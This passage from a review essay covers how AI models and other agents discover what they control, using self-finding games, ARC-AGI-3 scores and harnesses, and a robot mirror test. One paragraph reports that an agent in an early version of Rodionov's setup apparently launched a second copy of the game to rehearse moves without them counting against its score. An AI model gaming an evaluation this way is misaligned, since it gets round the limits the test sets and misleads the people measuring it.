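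The extended model explained features of performance in two sets of games that other models did not, particularly the difficulty of searching through possible ways to represent a problem. This suggests that people may be nearly optimal at finding their avatar once they know they have to look for it, but slower to realise that they need to look, for instance when control has passed to another square without warning.

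Paul, Ullman and colleagues (2023) call this whole set of abilities the "self". They say an agent has a self if it can centre itself in an environment and re-centre itself when it meets an unexpected problem. All four also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so their account develops the same team's ideas and doesn't independently confirm them.

The self-finding games support part of the proposal. Someone who plays nearly optimally must have worked out which candidate she controls and used that knowledge, so she must have the information the tag is supposed to carry in some form. This doesn't show that people store it as a separate tag, or that they recognise their own bodies in the same way. A player at a keyboard knows throughout the game which hands are hers. She only has to discover what they control, and she doesn't come to believe that a square on the screen is her body.

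The definition is also easy to satisfy. A short program can track four squares and update their probabilities, which would give it a representation of a located body with a tag. In phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, "minimal self" means something quite different. According to *Aidification of the self*, it refers to an implicit sense that one's experiences are one's own. A self-finding game can't test for that sense. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) are suitably cautious about a related test for AI models, treating success as a functional ability rather than evidence of self-awareness.

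The idea of a separate tag makes a prediction that a game could test. Suppose a player has learned which objects are dangerous and where the goal is, and control then passes from entity A to entity B. If her knowledge of the game is separate from the tag, she only has to move the tag, and the rest of what she knows should apply to B at once. An agent that has only learned which keys to press when A is near a danger would have to relearn much of the game.

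## Language and vision models that must find out what they control

A language model starts a new game with much of the knowledge that Tsividis and colleagues had to build into EMPA, because its training text describes the arrow keys, cursors and avatars of many games. In the puzzle with four squares, such a model could plan test key presses and rule out candidates within one episode. It would need no further training, because what it learns about the game stays in its *context*, the text and images it is currently processing. The attentive dynamics model, by contrast, had to train on the agent's play before its mask highlighted the chicken.

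A model that relies on earlier knowledge and a running record may wrongly assume that a game works like one it has read about, or lose a correct conclusion that drops out of its context. It also needs a chance to act. The vision-language models that did badly at picking out a humanoid robot had only a picture and a list of joint angles, so they couldn't test their guesses by acting.

### Games without instructions

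In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in machine reasoning, released 135 games that models can play, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action, or click on a cell. The keys have names like ACTION3, and nobody tells the player what they do or how to win. The designers also left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so the player can't find its avatar by looking for something that resembles a game character.

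Nothing changes until the player acts, but an object other than the avatar can move once per turn, whichever key the player presses. The change from one frame to the next is not enough to identify the avatar.

The game ls20 shows why. It has four direction keys and a bar showing how many steps are left (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*). Suppose an agent presses ACTION1, and a block moves up while the bar gets shorter. The agent might control either one. It then presses ACTION3, and the block moves left while the bar shrinks by the same amount as before. Only the block's change depends on which key the agent pressed. The released games are deterministic, so the agent doesn't have to repeat each press to check that the result wasn't random. In games with an undo action, it could try two keys from the same position, much as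 Bellemare and colleagues did by reloading a saved game.

After finding the avatar in ls20, the player must use an object that transforms a key to give it the right shape, then go to the exit door to leave the first level. The key's shape also responds to the player's actions, but only when the avatar is in the right place, as with the distant lights in Corcoll and colleagues' games. The second level adds pellets that refill the step counter, and the third gives the key a colour as well as a shape. By the eighth level, the player can see only part of the scene.

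### What the scores measure

ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for using few actions. If a level took a fairly good human player $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. Experiments count as actions, but thinking doesn't. If the human baseline is 20 actions, an agent that would otherwise match it but wastes two presses gets 83%. The people who set the baseline were also playing for the first time, so their totals include any presses they needed to find out what the keys did.

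The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level on their first attempt. A typical person may not be able to solve them all. In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%.

By November, these scores were long out of date. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%. But results depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with standard-harness scores reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

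| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping that reasoning and condensing older context. With these changes, the model solved all six levels of a game called cd82. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup makes comparisons between companies fair. Both positions are reasonable, but the difference in results between the two setups says more about what a model can find out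 than the ranking does, because a model that has worked out how a game responds can still play badly if it has to work it out again.

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures discovering the controls, inferring the goal and planning how to reach it, all together. In some games the player only clicks on parts of the picture, so there may be no avatar to find. A low score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can identify what it controls. The self-finding games of De Freitas and colleagues isolate that ability much better.

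A very high score is more informative because it means the agent wasted few key presses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, so it must usually have learned what its keys did about as quickly as people do. The released games are deterministic, so this result doesn't show how the model would handle unreliable keys or several identical squares moving at random.

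### How agents compare frames

StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. This helps most in games controlled by clicking, where the player has 4,096 cells to choose from and many clicks may do nothing. This prediction is a cruder form of the comparison that Bellemare and colleagues made for each pixel, and it doesn't identify what changed. If the program included the step bar in the picture, every action that used up a step would count as changing the picture.

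Rudakov and colleagues' program needs no training. It hides anything that looks like a status bar and then builds a map of the game, in which each distinct picture is a point and each action is an arrow from one picture to the next. The program tries an untested action if the current picture has one, and otherwise takes the shortest known route to a picture that does. In eight-hour runs, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games.

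With only 4,000 actions per game, it solved 10 levels across the three private games, while random play solved 6. A program that used GPT-4.1, an older language model, to write code to play the games solved 5. On these games in 2025, keeping careful track of what each action did helped more than a language model's general knowledge.

However, the program has no concept of an avatar. If a direction key moves a block right in one picture, the program doesn't predict that the same key will move it right in the next. Suppose a level has 60 places where the avatar can stand and four possible shapes for the in-game key. That makes 240 pictures, and testing four direction keys in each takes 960 actions, not counting the moves needed to get from one picture to another. If the in-game key can also have four colours, the tests take 3,840 actions. An agent that knows which block it moves can test each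 direction key once and predict most of the rest. Rudakov and colleagues' program had difficulty in ls20 from the third level onwards, where the in-game key gains a colour.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a language model write a Python program that expresses such general rules. The program predicts the next picture from the current game state and an action, so it is a forward model that a person can read. Whenever the agent changes the program, it is supposed to check that the new version still reproduces every observation so far. The agent then uses the program to plan, and carries out the plan in the real game until a predicted picture differs from the actual one.

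This gives the agent a quick way to correct a mistake about its avatar. If the program contains the rule "ACTION1 moves the blue block up" and the orange block moves instead, the next comparison fails. But the check can only reject rules that make a wrong prediction, so it can't determine which of two blocks the agent controls if they have always moved together. Rodionov also asks the model to keep simplifying its program, which should discourage rules that fit only one level.

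With GPT-5.5, this agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. The same model scored 0.43% on the official test. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the public games are easier than the private ones, but the gap is so large that the difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it.

In an early version of Rodionov's setup, an agent apparently started a second copy of the game and used it to try out moves without affecting its score. The test is meant to make agents learn from a limited number of actions, so Rodionov blocked the use of second copies and discarded the old results.

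Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, also have models write and test programs, but they separate two tasks that the avatar problem combines. The agent first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties to track, and then works out how actions change them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with their harness and 13% without it. Part of that gain comes from rerunning games that scored below 80, this time with the model set to think harder, and keeping the better result.

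Some harnesses work well only on certain games. The foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University. The harness raised the score from 0% to 97% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game. The 97% score shows that the model could read the grid well enough to play, so misreading the grid can't be the general explanation for the low scores in March.

By December, much smaller systems could do well too. The agent in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, uses a compressed open model without internet access. It tests possible game rules with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. A record of rejected ideas helps an agent find its avatar, because an agent that forgets it has ruled out a square may use more presses to test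 it again.

### Mistakes about what an action controls

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from May 2026, when both models still scored below 1%. The most common problem was that a model noticed the effect of an action but didn't turn it into a useful rule. In cd82, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that ACTION3 rotated a container, and two steps later it saw ACTION5 pour paint. Although it had learned what both actions controlled, it never combined them to paint the target pattern, and it scored 0%.

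The clearest mistake about the avatar came in ka59, a game with two characters and two targets. The player can switch between the characters, but Opus 4.7 thought a click had teleported the active one. An agent that attends only to its avatar's current position can easily confuse the two, because in both cases the keys start moving a character in a new place. Comparing the whole picture before and after the click should distinguish them, because the first character remains in its old place only after a switch.

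Opus 4.7 nevertheless won the first level in 37 actions, because its wrong theory happened to work there. It kept the theory in the second level and never recovered. An agent that learned only from winning would have had the same problem, since the win rewarded the mistaken belief. GPT-5.5 identified the second character as switchable but did not stick with that idea long enough to use it.

Opus 4.7 did better with mirrored movement in ar25, which it recognised by the fourth step, and it completed the first level. The mirroring resembles the earlier puzzle in which a fifth square goes left whenever A goes right. In the second level, the player can also move the line of reflection, and so controls more than before. The model didn't discover this until step 227, and then it began to assume rules that didn't exist.

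Knowledge of other games also caused errors. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as a version of Breakout, although the player is supposed to change a key and open a door. An agent with no such expectations would be slower to form a theory, but it wouldn't waste actions looking for a ball.

### A robot in front of a mirror

Ziliotto and colleagues tested a different kind of self-identification, in which a model has to find out the colour of a body it can't see directly. A vision-language model controls a humanoid robot in a simulated room and sees through its eyes. The room contains a mirror and three coloured cubes, and the robot has to go to the cube that matches its body. At each of up to 100 steps, the model can move forwards or backwards, turn by 30 degrees, or stop and choose a cube.

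The team ran eight models through 21 episodes in each condition. The table shows the share of episodes in which the model chose the right cube. Picking one of the three cubes at random would give 0.33.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
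| Gemma4 31B | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

With only 21 episodes, small differences mean little. The standard errors are mostly around 0.1, and the difference between 0.71 and 0.67 is a single episode.

With a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 19 times out of 21, far more often than guessing would explain. Without one, it still chose correctly 11 times, although nothing in the room should have revealed its colour. A model that guessed every time would do at least that well in about 6% of such tests, so it isn't very surprising that one of eight models did. The combined results also suggest luck, because about a third of all eight models' choices without a mirror were right, as expected from guessing. A hidden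 clue that gave away the colour to every model would have raised that share.

Given the control result, some of the 19 successes behind Claude's 0.91 were probably guesses. If Claude guesses correctly half the time when it can't tell, as it did without the mirror, then it got the answer from the mirror in about 80% of episodes. If its true rate of correct guesses is one in three, the figure is about 86%. Adding the mirror raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's successes only from 8 to 9, so its 0.43 is hardly evidence of self-recognition.

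The very low scores without a mirror aren't failures, because Ziliotto and colleagues told the models to keep exploring when uncertain, and a model that did so without ever choosing a cube scored zero. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose in only 9 of its 21 episodes and was right in 3. GPT-5.1 chose at about step 98, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose after about 15 steps. Subtracting the scores without a mirror from those with one would make a cautious model seem to benefit more from the mirror than one that chooses readily, even if both read reflections equally well.

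The third condition restored the mirror, but the model's instructions began by telling it that it was a robot of a different colour. Claude fell from 19 successes to 3, even though the mirror came into its view in every episode. GPT-5.1 succeeded 11 times with or without the false statement. Developers use these opening instructions to tell a model what it is, and models learn to rely on them, so Claude's drop doesn't necessarily mean that it trusts text over vision in general. A model told that it is red could reasonably take a blue robot in a mirror for a different robot. Moving and watching whether the blue robot moved too would have helped it find out.

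The fourth condition added between one and six other robots, which moved around and could have similar colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 15 successes, compared with 9 without the other robots. Their presence should make the task harder, so the improvement is probably luck. Claude named a wrong colour for itself before the mirror came into view in nine episodes, compared with three when it was alone, possibly because it mistook another robot for its reflection. In all nine, it named the right colour at some point after the mirror appeared, though it didn't always choose the right cube.

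In a fifth condition, the reflection was partly hidden. Claude's score fell to 0.48 and no other model exceeded 0.24. These scores are harder to interpret because the models' task was to explore the room and observe the other robots. They had to fill in an "identification" field in each reply, but nobody asked them to work out their own colour. A low score could mean that a model couldn't recognise itself or that it didn't treat doing so as part of the task.

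All eight models are older than the ones that now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-3, so these figures describe the models of early 2026. Success on the unfamiliar grid games also does not imply success here, because reading a reflection in a three-dimensional room takes different skills.

Even the successes don't show that the models recognised themselves by movement. At each step, a model received one picture and a short written history, but not the previous picture. To check whether a figure in the mirror had turned when it turned, the model would have had to compare the new picture with its own description of the last one. A model that knows how mirrors work could more easily pick out the right figure from a single still picture. A robot that faces a flat mirror squarely sees its own reflection straight ahead, looking back at it, while the reflections of robots standing elsewhere appear to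 the side. The team had also told the models to use "mirror evidence", so they didn't have to discover that the surface was a mirror.

A stricter test would borrow from Bahrick and Watson's experiment with the infants' legs. The experimenters could place a robot of another colour behind a window that looks like a mirror. This robot would stand where the reflection should be and face the right way, but move independently. A model that relies on appearance would mistake the other robot's colour for its own. A model that checks whether the figure follows its movements would detect the difference after a turn or two, provided that it had access to the earlier frames.
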